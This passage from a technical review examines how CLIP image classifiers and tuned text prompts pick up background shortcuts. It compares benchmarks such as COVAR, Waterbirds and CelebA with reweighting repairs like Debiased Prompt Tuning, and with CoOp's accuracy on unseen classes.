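*Concept Regions Matter* also introduces COVAR, a test set that doesn't depend on where CLIP fails. It starts with 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes, including vehicles and furniture as well as animals. An image-editing model placed each object on the same 20 backgrounds, from a beach to a living room, to make 33,000 images. Adding 11 altered copies of each, with the object smaller, flipped, rotated or seen from another angle, brings the total to 396,000.

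OpenAI's ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on the images with new backgrounds than on the original photographs. Accuracy barely fell for chimpanzees and warplanes but fell by more than 50 points for slugs and water ouzels. Any damage the editing model did to the images adds to the drop. According to the heatmaps, the background caused 15.6% of the errors, more than twice the share on CounterAnimal, but confusions between lookalikes were still far more common.

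Shrinking the object made the background matter much more. Accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the share of background-driven errors rose to 33.9%. A new viewpoint lowered accuracy about as much (26.1%) but barely changed the share of errors due to the background (16.8%), so accuracy alone would not distinguish these two kinds of failure.

### Model size and data quality

Wang and colleagues found that larger CLIP models had smaller drops on CounterAnimal, while more training data made little difference. Increasing the training set from 400 million to about two billion LAION pairs reduced the drop for a ViT-L/14 only from 17.6 to 16.0 points. Removing poorly matched or low-quality pairs helped more. The drop was 9.4 points with DataComp-1B and 10.2 with DFN-2B, both of which are filtered datasets.

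These models are also more accurate on the easy photographs, which leaves less room for a drop. A ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B scores 85.0% on easy and 70.6% on hard photographs, almost the same as OpenAI's much larger ViT-L/14. Filtered data and a larger model both raise accuracy, but in this comparison neither gives better results than the other on hard photographs at the same easy accuracy. Wang and colleagues did find that both still helped when they compared models against the overall trend between easy and hard accuracy.

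COVAR offers a second check. The last column of the table is each model's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that the cluster method traced to the background.

| Model | Training data | Drop on CounterAnimal (points) | Accuracy on COVAR's new backgrounds | COVAR images with a background-driven error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 15.1 | 56.5% | 7.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 16.0 | 59.7% | 6.8% |
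| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 12.6 | 60.2% | 6.5% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 10.6 | 61.6% | 6.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 10.2 | 59.1% | 6.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 9.4 | 62.2% | 5.9% |

Among the three LAION-2B models, the drop on CounterAnimal shrinks by a third as the model grows, but background-driven errors on COVAR stay the same, so larger models may mainly be better at telling similar animals apart. Models trained on filtered data do slightly better on both measures, though the differences on COVAR are about one point. *Concept Regions Matter* also recommends smaller patches, because a DataComp-trained ViT-B/16 had a smaller share of background-driven errors than a ViT-B/32 (14.2% versus 23.6%). But among OpenAI's models, the ViT-B/16 had the larger share on the same images (15.6% versus 14.0%).

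### What a tuned prompt inherits

A text prompt inherits the background information in CLIP's fixed image embeddings and the weight that the text embeddings already give that information. Changing the prompt's wording can reduce this weight a little. Averaging the 80 templates reduced the accuracy drop on CounterAnimal from 15.1 to 12.5 points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and from 16.5 to 16.0 for its ViT-B/16.

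*From What to How* found no such benefit for the spurious cues it collected. It measured how reliably a class text scored true images of the class above misleading ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A longer class description can clarify an ambiguous name such as "crane", but it doesn't remove background features such as water from the image embedding. Longer descriptions raised this measure by 0.135 for ambiguous names but changed it by only −0.001 for spurious visual cues, well within the margin of error.

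The shortcut CLIP has before tuning can be weak compared with the one it learns in training. Wang and colleagues put objects from nine classes on coloured backgrounds, with 80% of each class on one colour. Before training on these images, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scored 73.1% on a test set with the same colour pattern and 71.2% on one where objects appeared on other classes' colours. After they fine-tuned it with CLIP's own matching loss, the scores were 97.9% and 21.0%. Naming the background colour in the captions lowered the second score to 1.7%. They also proved, for a simplified CLIP with linear encoders, that the matching loss ties an object's name to its background when the two nearly always occur together and the background is prominent enough. Their fine-tuning changed the model's weights, which prompt tuning does not, so a learned context would probably acquire a weaker shortcut.

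### Finding a shortcut that nobody has named

CounterAnimal and COVAR can reveal only shortcuts involving the backgrounds on their lists. The cluster method needs no list, because it will flag any region outside the object. But it can't isolate a cue that doesn't occupy its own region, such as a colour cast over the whole image.

*From What to How* presents a method for finding such cues. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each image embedding as a combination of a few components from a large dictionary, here 64 out of 30,000. Many components respond to one recognisable thing, such as a watermark. The researchers then estimated how much each component adds to an image's similarity with a class text. They looked at images that scored high for a class but showed something else, and flagged any component whose contribution was more than three standard deviations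 above its mean on the class's own images. A person then looked at the images to work out what the component stood for.

The final collection contains 76 cases of ambiguous words, 78 of compound names, 21 of text inside the image and 57 of spurious visual cues. CLIP beat linear classifiers on the spurious cues and lost to them on ambiguous names and text, but this comparison also has a selection problem. Earlier researchers had catalogued 50 of the spurious cues in ImageNet, and the linear classifiers were trained on ImageNet images. The other cases were found by looking for mistakes made by CLIP's text embeddings, which favours the linear classifiers. Linear classifiers also don't use class names, so ambiguous names can't mislead them.

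A test on skin lesions shows how this could work for a tuned model. The researchers trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma from the frozen image embeddings of a CLIP model specialised in skin images. One of the components that mattered most for "not melanoma" represented a red hue, which nobody had specified in advance. Adding red to the test images reduced accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%. When the researchers retrained the classifier with random shifts along the red direction of the embeddings, the drop in accuracy shrank from about 21 points to 5.

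The automatic flag can miss the most common shortcuts because it compares each component with its usual contribution on the class's own images. If nearly every photograph of a gull includes the sea, a large contribution from the sea is normal for "gull", and a picture of empty sea may not be flagged. The researchers found the red hue differently, by inspecting the components with the largest contributions.

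## Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift: what tuning does to rare groups, and repair by reweighting

CounterAnimal and COVAR measure CLIP before tuning. Measuring the effect of a learned context requires training images with a known spurious feature and test images from every group. Most researchers use Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift. In the main comparison, CoOp raises worst-group accuracy on one of these datasets, lowers it sharply on another and hardly changes it on the third.

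### The three datasets

Phan, Wilson and Lei (2024), in *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness*, list the group sizes for Waterbirds and CelebA.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 |
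| CelebA | women, not blond | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | men, not blond | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | women, blond | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | men, blond | 1,387 | 180 |

In Waterbirds, the correlation is equally strong for both labels. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that some of the labels are wrong.

In CelebA the task is to decide whether a person is blond. Hair color is correlated with gender, since women make up 94% of the blond people and 52% of the others. In the training set, the odds of being blond are about 1 to 3 for a woman and about 1 to 48 for a man. A classifier that has learned these frequencies needs evidence from the hair to be about 15 times as strong to label a man blond as to label a woman blond. This problem has little effect on average accuracy, because blond men are less than 1% of the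 images, and a classifier that always answered "not blond" would score 85%.

The two datasets also differ in where the cue is. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) reports that background patches rank above bird patches in every Waterbirds group, whereas on CelebA the object ranks above the background. Cutting out the background on CelebA would therefore not remove the gender cue.

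MetaShift consists of ordinary photographs of cats and dogs. Jiang and colleagues use a version in which the cats are mostly indoors and the dogs mostly outdoors, but they give no group sizes. Phan and colleagues use a version whose training images show cats on sofas (231 images) or beds (380) and dogs with benches (145) or bikes (367), and whose test images show cats or dogs near shelves. Results on the two versions are not comparable.

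### What CoOp does to the worst group

Jiang and colleagues tuned CoOp on the full training sets, with 50 passes and three random seeds. These are their results in percent.

| Dataset | Image encoder | Worst group, zero-shot | Worst group, CoOp | Average, zero-shot | Average, CoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 43.2 | 58.4 | 84.0 | 90.8 |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 40.0 | 49.1 | 77.0 | 84.3 |
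| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 82.9 | 23.9 | 85.8 | 94.4 |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 62.7 | 32.2 | 73.5 | 95.3 |
| MetaShift | ViT-L/14 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 96.2 | 96.6 |
| MetaShift | ResNet-50 | 84.6 | 83.1 | 95.1 | 94.1 |

With ViT-L/14, average accuracy rises on all three datasets, so someone who looked only at the average would approve the tuned classifier each time.

On CelebA, tuning adds a shortcut. The tuned classifier's accuracy is 94.4% on average but 23.9% on its worst group. That group must be blond men, because 23.9% accuracy on blond women would alone bring the average below 91%. Before tuning, the worst group had 82.9% accuracy. It can't have been blond men, because the test set has 180 of them, and getting 149 right gives 82.8% while getting 150 right gives 83.3%. This fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that CLIP had not learned this shortcut, though they gave no figures for it. CoOp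 also lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA to between 22% and 32% for the four other models that Jiang and colleagues tried.

In the main results, prompt tuning improves worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, which suggests that it weakens a shortcut CLIP already had. The paper's introduction instead claims that prompt tuning significantly reduces accuracy on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Among the additional models, worst-group accuracy fell for CLIP ViT-B/32 (45.5% to 40.3%) and for ALIGN, a similar model from Google (53.7% to 26.3%), but it rose for the other two.

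The background may affect predictions as much as before even when accuracy on the worst group improves. Yang and colleagues measured the untuned classifier's accuracy on each group.

| Group | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel images |
|---|---|---|
| landbirds on land | 93.4% | 99.3% |
| landbirds on water | 44.9% | 90.2% |
| waterbirds on land | 59.0% | 34.0% |
| waterbirds on water | 91.6% | 55.6% |

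The larger model labels 44% of waterbirds "landbird" even when they are on water. It is biased toward "landbird" whatever the background, and a prompt can correct that by raising every "waterbird" score by the same amount. If the scores follow a logistic distribution, the best such shift would raise worst-group accuracy from 34% to about 69% for this model and from 45% to about 52% for the ResNet-50, without changing the influence of the background. Jiang and colleagues report smaller gains, to 58.4% and 49.1%, which a shift of this kind could explain.

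Phan and colleagues tuned prompts for the same two models as Yang and colleagues and got larger gains, reaching 84.3% and 64.6%. A uniform shift can't account for these gains, so their learned context must also have given the bird more weight relative to the background.

MetaShift is too small to show much. The worst-group accuracies fit a group of 65 test images, since 59 out of 65 is 90.8%. Each image would then change the accuracy by 1.5 points, so the ResNet-50's drop from 84.6% to 83.1% would be a difference of one image.

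### Why the baselines disagree

Other researchers report quite different baselines for the same datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, including zero-shot results from *SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

| Source | Model | Waterbirds, zero-shot | Waterbirds, CoOp | CelebA, zero-shot | CelebA, CoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 43.2 | 58.4 | 82.9 | 23.9 |
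| *Project-Probe-Aggregate* | ViT-L/14 | 26.5 | 74.0 | 27.0 | 26.7 |
| Ye and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 27.6 | – | 74.0 | – |
| Phan and colleagues | ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 34.0 | 84.3 | – | – |

The two CelebA figures from *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, 27.0% before tuning and 26.7% after, probably describe different groups, so their similarity doesn't show that tuning changed nothing. The zero-shot average is 85.9%, so the group at 27.0% must be a blond one, because either non-blond group is large enough to pull the average below 75%. It can't be blond men, because the nearest possible accuracies for that group are 26.7% and 27.2%. The zero-shot classifier therefore missed most blond women, whom a gender shortcut would have made easier to recognise. The likely cause is the wording of the class texts, which would also explain why changing the wording alone raised the figure to 66.9%.

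CoOp's results on Waterbirds range from 58.4% to 84.3%, partly because papers differ in how they choose which version of the tuned classifier to keep. Phan and colleagues and *Project-Probe-Aggregate* save the classifier at intervals during tuning and keep the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set. This selection requires group labels for the validation images and favours versions that rely less on the background, even if the training loss ignores groups. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, list CoOp as using no group labels.

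### Letting CLIP label the backgrounds

The two-cue example suggested giving rare combinations as much weight in the loss as common ones, but this requires knowing which images have rare combinations. GroupDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds, uses a group label for every training image and concentrates each training step on the group with the highest loss. Jiang and colleagues' method, Debiased Prompt Tuning, replaces those labels with CLIP's predictions.

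A person first names the spurious feature and writes a text for each of its values, and CLIP gives every training image the label of the closest text. Combined with the known class label, this puts each image in one of the four groups. Tuning then proceeds as in CoOp, except that each image's loss is multiplied by a weight for its group:

```
w_g  is proportional to  (1 / N_g) × exp( η × (1 − p_g) )
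```

N_g is the number of images in group g, and p_g is the average probability that the classifier currently gives their correct class. The first factor compensates for group size and the second for difficulty. The setting η controls how much difficulty counts; values from 5 to 10 worked well, and very large ones made results worse. The method then divides the weights by a constant for each class, so that landbirds and waterbirds count equally overall. It re-estimates the weights on every batch and moves them only 30% of the way to the new estimate, to keep them stable.

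The waterbirds comprise 56 images on land and 1,057 on water. If η were 0, each image on land would weigh about 19 times as much as one on water, and the two groups would contribute equally. Suppose instead that η is 5 and the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 on land and 0.9 on water. The difficulty factors are then 20.1 and 1.6, so the 56 images on land receive 92% of the weight for waterbirds, and each counts about 230 times as much as an image on water. As the classifier improves on the rare group, the two groups' shares of the weight become more equal.

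The results, again in percent, come close to those of GroupDRO with true labels.

| Dataset | Image encoder | GroupDRO, worst group | GroupDRO, average | Debiased Prompt Tuning, worst group | Debiased Prompt Tuning, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 87.4 | 91.9 | 86.5 | 90.2 |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 83.7 | 88.2 | 81.2 | 83.3 |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 88.9 | 91.0 | 88.4 | 89.7 |
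| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 88.5 | 92.4 | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| MetaShift | ViT-L/14 | 92.8 | 96.3 | 93.8 | 96.0 |
| MetaShift | ResNet-50 | 86.8 | 93.8 | 87.7 | 93.4 |

With ViT-L/14, reweighting lowers CoOp's average accuracy by 0.6 points on Waterbirds and MetaShift, and by 4.7 points on CelebA. Among 10,000 CelebA faces with the same mix of groups as the training set, 85 are blond men. The reweighted classifier gets about 55 more of them right but makes about 470 more mistakes overall. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much more an error on a rare group matters, which accuracy doesn't measure.

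Jiang and colleagues also tried other sources of group labels, keeping everything else the same. Each cell in the table below gives the ViT-L/14 results for Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, in that order.

| Source of the group labels | Accuracy of the labels in the worst group | Worst-group accuracy after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| clustering the image embeddings | 17.9 / 62.4 / 13.3 | 47.8 / 83.9 / 92.3 |
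| mistakes of an ordinary classifier | 16.1 / 16.5 / 40.3 | 63.2 / 55.6 / 91.6 |
| CLIP with texts | 72.0 / 97.1 / 85.3 | 86.5 / 88.4 / 93.8 |
| true labels | – | 87.1 / 88.3 / 92.3 |

Good labels matter on Waterbirds. On MetaShift, clusters that are nearly useless as labels do as well as the true labels, so the method's success there is weak evidence that the labelling step works. The gain over CoOp on MetaShift, from 90.8% to 93.8%, would be two photographs out of 65.

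None of this changes the image embeddings, so the frozen encoder must already have held enough information about the birds to classify most of the rare images. Hill and colleagues found something similar in ordinary networks when they studied a popular repair that retrains only the last layer of a ResNet-50 or a language model on held-out data. They traced its success mainly to a better balance of groups in that data. When the held-out images were as unbalanced as the training set, retraining brought no improvement.

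Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires someone to know the spurious feature and be able to name it, and requires CLIP to recognise it. A correlation with a particular camera's noise would meet neither condition.

### Moving all the groups at once

Phan and colleagues require true group labels, as GroupDRO does, but try to make better use of them. They object that a few mislabelled or highly atypical images can give a group a high loss, and that a method that always prioritises the worst group will then fit those images at the expense of other groups.

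Controllable Prompt Tuning computes a separate loss gradient for each of the four groups, then looks for the mixture of these gradients that best evens out the losses. It measures evenness by converting the losses to proportions with the softmax function and taking their entropy, which is highest when all four losses are equal. The update must not raise the loss of the worst group and may raise the others only by a limited amount. Finding the mixture is a small linear program with one unknown per group, so it adds little time. Once the losses are nearly equal, the method averages the gradients.

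The "controllable" part is a list of four numbers, one per group, that multiply the losses before balancing. Larger numbers for the common groups push the result toward higher average accuracy. Each choice of numbers requires tuning again, but only a few context vectors need to be stored for it.

| Method, tuning only the prompt, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, worst group | ResNet-50, average | ViT-L/14 (336 pixels), worst group | ViT-L/14 (336 pixels), average |
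|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary prompt tuning | 64.6 | 85.7 | 84.3 | 97.4 |
| GroupDRO | 76.7 | 81.0 | 90.5 | 95.8 |
| Controllable Prompt Tuning, equal numbers | 79.8 | 81.8 | 91.9 | 95.6 |
| Controllable Prompt Tuning, favouring common groups | 78.4 | 83.3 | 90.2 | 97.0 |

With the larger model, the advantage over GroupDRO is 1.4 points, or about nine images if the worst group is waterbirds on land. The method does offer another option, shown in the last row, with almost the same worst-group accuracy as GroupDRO and a higher average. Phan and colleagues also report 92.0% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 58.3% for ordinary prompt tuning. They used a vision transformer without a text encoder, so this result is not direct evidence about CLIP's text prompts.

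### Finding the rare images without naming the feature

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* finds the rare images by building a deliberately poor classifier, without needing group labels for the training images or a name for the spurious feature.

The first step removes from each image embedding the components along the class text embeddings, which for Waterbirds are the embeddings of "waterbird" and "landbird". A linear classifier trained on what remains has much less information about the bird, so it relies more on the background. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* proves this for linear regression, provided that the spurious feature is correlated with the removed part.

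The bad classifier's mistakes are then likely to be images with unusual backgrounds. On Waterbirds with the ResNet-50, it misclassified 80.4% of the images in the worst group, and that group made up 44.3% of its mistakes. For an earlier method that used the mistakes of zero-shot CLIP, the figures were 46.4% and 15.6%.

Each class now has two provisional groups, the images that were classified correctly and those that were not. The second step trains a classifier to predict the group, with a handicap for rare ones:

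```
training score of group g  =  s_g  +  λ × ln(share of group g in the training set)
```

Here s_g is the score that the classifier computes from the image, and λ is a setting that worked best near 1. With the true group sizes and λ = 1, the score for waterbirds on land starts 2.94 below the score for waterbirds on water. The classifier has to learn a higher s_g to compensate, and it keeps that higher score when the penalty is removed at test time. The penalty equals the 2.94 that the background was worth in the two-cue example, so it offsets exactly what the classifier would have learned from the imbalance. The last step adds up the weights of the two groups in each class, leaving an ordinary classifier with one set of weights per class.

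The main version trains these weights directly, but the same procedure works with a learned context for each group. For the ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy with CoOp rose from 61.7% to 83.0% on Waterbirds, from 35.0% to 90.0% on CelebA and from 75.4% to 89.0% on MetaShift. Average accuracy fell by 8.6 points on Waterbirds and 2.6 on CelebA, and rose slightly on MetaShift. For ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.0% to 87.4% on Waterbirds, from 26.7% to 85.6% on CelebA and from 91.9% to 93.7% on MetaShift.

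Tests with the directly trained weights left out one part at a time. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 29.4% without the handicap, 70.0% with the handicap but without removing the class directions, and 91.1% with both. Using true group labels added only 0.4 points.

The method still uses some group labels because, like the baselines above, it uses worst-group accuracy on the validation set to choose which version of the classifier to keep. BAR, a dataset of six human actions in typical places, has no validation set, so the researchers kept the final version. Worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14 was still higher than with ordinary training of the same weights, but only slightly (91.5% compared with 89.0%).

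### Repairs that change the model

Two further methods change CLIP's weights, so a user of a frozen model could not apply them without modification. They are relevant here because of how they find or describe the shortcut.

Yang and colleagues train only the projection layers, which map each encoder's output into the shared space. After a person confirms that a feature is spurious, extra loss terms pull embeddings from the same group together and push those from different groups apart. One version applies these terms to texts that mention the background, and another applies them to images, which requires background labels.

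On Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues' method reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.5% with the ResNet-50 and 90.5% with ViT-L/14 on 336-pixel images. Training the same layers with CLIP's ordinary matching loss reached 77.1% and 89.7%, so the method's extra terms hardly changed accuracy. They had more effect on Grad-CAM heatmaps, which Yang and colleagues scored by how well each overlapped a box drawn around the bird. For the ResNet-50's worst group, the score was 0.48 before training and 0.59 after their method with image labels. It fell to 0.27 after GroupDRO, even though GroupDRO raised accuracy on that group from 44.9% to 73.7%. If the heatmaps are right, a classifier can become much more accurate on rare groups without relying more on the bird.

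Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *RaVL*, search for the shortcut automatically in a model that has already been fine-tuned. They cut validation images into regions, compute an embedding for each region, and group similar regions into clusters, which might correspond to flowers or butterflies. Two scores then single out the suspicious clusters:

1. The influence score looks at misclassified images and asks how often the region that best matches the wrong class belongs to the cluster. The method discards clusters below 0.25.
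2. The performance gap compares accuracy on images of a class with and without the cluster, and gives more weight to clusters that split the class evenly. The cluster with the largest total gap over all classes comes out on top.

A second round of fine-tuning uses a loss that matches class names with the other regions and penalises similarity between class names and the suspicious regions.

To test the search, Varma and colleagues planted known correlations in training data, such as a red rectangle paired with one digit, and kept 654 fine-tuned models that had learned them. On average, 61.8% of the ten top-ranked regions contained the planted feature, rising to 91.1% for the strongest shortcuts. The closest competitor was a random ordering, at 21.2%, and the paper reports the difference as a 191% improvement. The regions came from hand-drawn boxes, which a user might not have. In the 106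 cases where the search worked best, worst-group accuracy was 31.0% with ordinary fine-tuning, 37.7% when the rare images were repeated more often, and 40.8% with the repair.

The search found that an unmodified CLIP ViT-B/16 was 48.2 points more accurate on "fast food restaurant" when a shop sign with text was visible. Most people would use the sign too, so relying on it may not be a fault.

### What each method must know beforehand

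| Method | What it trains | Name of the spurious feature | Group labels for training images | Group labels for validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO on prompts | context vectors | yes | yes | yes |
| Debiased Prompt Tuning | context vectors | yes | no, CLIP guesses them | no |
| Controllable Prompt Tuning | context vectors | yes | yes | yes |
| *Project-Probe-Aggregate* | class weights or context vectors | no | no | yes |
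| Yang and colleagues | projection layers | yes | only for the image version | yes |
| *RaVL* | CLIP's own weights | no | no | no, only class labels |

Every reweighting method also needs some rare images in the training set, and the usual setting for prompt tuning may not supply any. If 16 waterbirds are drawn at random from the Waterbirds training set, there is about a 44% chance that none is on land, which leaves no images of that group to upweight. There is little evidence on small samples. Phan and colleagues cut the Waterbirds training set to 20% of its size, which leaves about 11 waterbirds on land, and their method still beat GroupDRO trained on the whole set. But that experiment used the vision transformer without a text encoder, and it still had 959 training images, compared with the 32 that CoOp would normally use for two classes.

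## CoOp on unseen classes and on altered versions of ImageNet

Most papers on prompt tuning measure accuracy on unseen classes and on altered versions of ImageNet, not on group tests such as Waterbirds and CelebA. Readers can easily take a low score on unseen classes or altered images as a sign that the prompt has learned shortcuts. CoOp loses accuracy on unseen classes, though much less than one would expect from its best-known scores, and background shortcuts are only one of four explanations for the loss. It doesn't lose accuracy on the altered versions of ImageNet.

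### The 2022 scores and a 2026 rerun

The best-known scores come from the CoCoOp paper, where Zhou and colleagues introduced the test with base and unseen classes. They used CLIP's ViT-B/16 and four context vectors initialized from "a photo of a". In 2026, Li and colleagues reran CoOp for their FVG-PT paper, with 10 passes through the training images. These are the average scores over the 11 datasets, in percent.

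| Classifier | Base classes | Unseen classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 69.34 | 74.22 | 71.70 |
| CoOp, 2022 | 82.69 | 63.22 | 71.66 |
| CoCoOp, 2022 | 80.47 | 71.69 | 75.83 |
| CoOp, 2026 rerun | 80.94 | 70.03 | 75.09 |

In the 2022 comparison, CoOp gained 13.4 points on the base classes and lost 11.0 on the unseen ones, so its harmonic mean was no better than the zero-shot classifier's. In the rerun, it gained 11.6 points and lost 4.2. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) got nearly the same result as the rerun when they ran CoOp for *DePT*, with 81.50% on base classes and 69.77% on unseen ones.

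Zhou and colleagues credited CoCoOp's better accuracy on unseen classes to its image-specific prompts. They ruled out its larger number of parameters as the cause by giving CoOp 60 context vectors, which lowered CoOp's accuracy on unseen ImageNet classes from 67.88% to 65.34%. But they trained CoCoOp for only 10 passes, because it is slow. In the rerun, CoOp also trained for 10 passes, and CoCoOp's lead on unseen classes shrank from 8.5 points to 1.7.

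The next table breaks down accuracy on the unseen classes by dataset.

| Dataset | Classes | Zero-shot | CoOp, 2022 | CoOp, 2026 rerun | Rerun minus zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 68.14 | 67.88 | 68.93 | +0.79 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 397 | 75.35 | 65.89 | 73.84 | −1.51 |
| StanfordCars | 196 | 74.89 | 60.40 | 69.70 | −5.19 |
| Flowers102 | 102 | 77.80 | 59.67 | 71.42 | −6.38 |
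| Caltech101 (objects) | 101 | 94.00 | 89.81 | 94.65 | +0.65 |
| Food101 | 101 | 91.22 | 82.26 | 91.48 | +0.26 |
| UCF101 (actions) | 101 | 77.50 | 56.05 | 77.72 | +0.22 |
| FGVCAircraft | 100 | 36.29 | 22.30 | 31.01 | −5.28 |
| DTD (textures) | 47 | 59.90 | 41.18 | 48.67 | −11.23 |
| OxfordPets | 37 | 97.26 | 95.29 | 97.04 | −0.22 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 64.05 | 54.74 | 45.87 | −18.18 |

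In the 2022 results, CoOp was less accurate than the zero-shot classifier on all 11 datasets. In the rerun, it was slightly more accurate than the zero-shot classifier on four of them and within two points on two more. The largest loss in 2022, 21.5 points on UCF101, disappeared in the rerun. The remaining loss comes from five datasets, with almost two thirds of it from DTD and EuroSAT.

The EuroSAT figure is uncertain. The dataset has only five classes in each half, so a change in how the classifier treats one class can move the score by several points. Marouf, Oublal and colleagues (2026) trained CoOp on EuroSAT with three random seeds in *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, and the harmonic mean had a standard deviation of 5.75 points.

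### How the loss grows with training

The 2022 comparison used CoOp's code, which defaults to 200 passes for 16 images per class (50 on ImageNet). If Zhou and colleagues kept that default, they trained the prompt on each image 20 times as often as in the 2026 rerun. *Plug-and-play Class-aware Knowledge Injection for Prompt Learning with Visual-Language Model* (Yin, Pu and colleagues, 2026) adds two short runs of 5 passes each, one with 1 image per class and one with 4. The table below orders the runs by training length. The averages cover Flowers102, DTD, OxfordPets, StanfordCars and UCF101.

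| Run | Images per class | Passes | Base, five datasets | Unseen, five datasets | Base, DTD | Unseen, DTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0 | 0 | 70.1 | 77.5 | 53.2 | 59.9 |
| CoOp, 2026 | 1 | 5 | 74.8 | 73.8 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| CoOp, 2026 | 4 | 5 | 80.8 | 73.5 | 66.5 | 53.4 |
| CoOp, 2026 rerun | 16 | 10 | 84.4 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 48.7 |
| CoOp, 2022 | 16 | 200 by default | 86.7 | 62.5 | 79.4 | 41.2 |

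On DTD, each longer run does better on the base classes and worse on the unseen ones, and the trade-off gets steadily worse. Between the last two rows, the prompt gains 1.2 points on the base classes and loses 7.5 on the unseen ones. On Flowers102, the longer run similarly gains 0.8 points on the base classes and loses 11.8 on the unseen ones. StanfordCars is an exception, because the extra training raises base accuracy by 9.0 points, about as much as it lowers accuracy on the unseen classes.

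Li and colleagues used a higher learning rate than the original CoOp, and Yin and colleagues used a different optimiser, so the table can't isolate the effect of the number of training passes. Testing one model at several points in a single training run avoids this problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *Rethinking Misalignment in Vision-Language Model Adaptation from a Causal Perspective*, tuning MaPLe on DTD. Accuracy on base classes rose throughout, while accuracy on unseen classes rose at first and then fell. This is the usual pattern of overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training task by learning details that don't generalise.

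Training length seems to matter more than the number of images. A prompt tuned on four images per class should pick up far more chance correlations than one tuned on 16, yet it loses about as much accuracy on unseen classes (4.0 points compared with 4.6). It had much less time to learn those correlations, since it processed 20 images per class in total, counting repeats, and the other prompt processed 160.

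### When base and unseen classes arrive together

All these scores come from separate tests, in which the classifier chooses only among the classes of one half. *DeCoOp* (2024) objects that this assumes the user knows whether an image shows a class used in tuning or a new one. Someone who tunes a prompt on 50 species of flower and then adds 50 more to the list doesn't know this, and the classifier can label a photograph of a new species as an old one.

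Zhou and colleagues ran a test of this kind in the CoCoOp paper, with all the classes of each dataset on one list. The zero-shot classifier averaged 65.22%, CoOp 65.55% and CoCoOp 69.13%. CoOp's advantage over the zero-shot classifier was therefore 0.3 points, down from 1.2 points when base and unseen classes were tested separately and the two accuracies averaged. The advantage presumably shrank because tuning raised the scores of the base classes for images from either half. These figures come from the 2022 version of CoOp, and a prompt trained for 10 passes would probably do better.

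### Backgrounds as the cause

Li and colleagues attribute the failures of prompt tuning to attention shifting from the object to the background. They drew Grad-CAM heatmaps for CLIP and CoOp on images where the two models' predictions differed. The heatmaps for misclassified images often highlighted the background.

In CoOp, such a shift can only come from the text embeddings, because tuning leaves the image encoder unchanged. The heatmaps are consistent with an acquired shortcut, but they don't show that the shortcut caused the error. A classifier that can't tell two flowers apart may also produce a diffuse heatmap.

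The scores by dataset are evidence against backgrounds being the main cause. The two largest losses in the rerun are on DTD, which contains close-up textures, and EuroSAT, which contains satellite images of land. Neither dataset shows objects in front of a background. On the other nine datasets, the average loss was only 1.9 points.

Photographs of the unseen classes also show them in their usual surroundings, so a learned context that works like "the habitat of a" could help on these classes as easily as it could hurt. It hurts only if the text encoder associates a new class name with the wrong surroundings, or if the context has learned something that applies only to the base classes.

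Direct intervention gave no support either, since unseen accuracy fell from 70.03% to 63.45% when Li and colleagues trained an add-on to favour the object. (The add-on learned from base classes only, so it may have overfitted them in its own way.)

Backgrounds could still explain part of the larger losses in 2022. CoOp lost an average of 10.3 points that year on the nine datasets other than DTD and EuroSAT. UCF101, which had the largest loss, consists of actions that tend to happen in particular places. A prompt trained for a long time could have learned those places, but the accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell whether it did.

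### Channels that serve only the base classes

The DePT paper offers an explanation that doesn't involve backgrounds. An image embedding and a text embedding each have 512 numbers, or channels, and their cosine similarity is the sum of 512 products, one per channel. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each channel helps to separate the classes:

```
importance of channel r  =  average over images j of

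         max(0, e_correct[r] × f_j[r])
    -----------------------------------------
    mean over classes i of max(0, e_i[r] × f_j[r])
```

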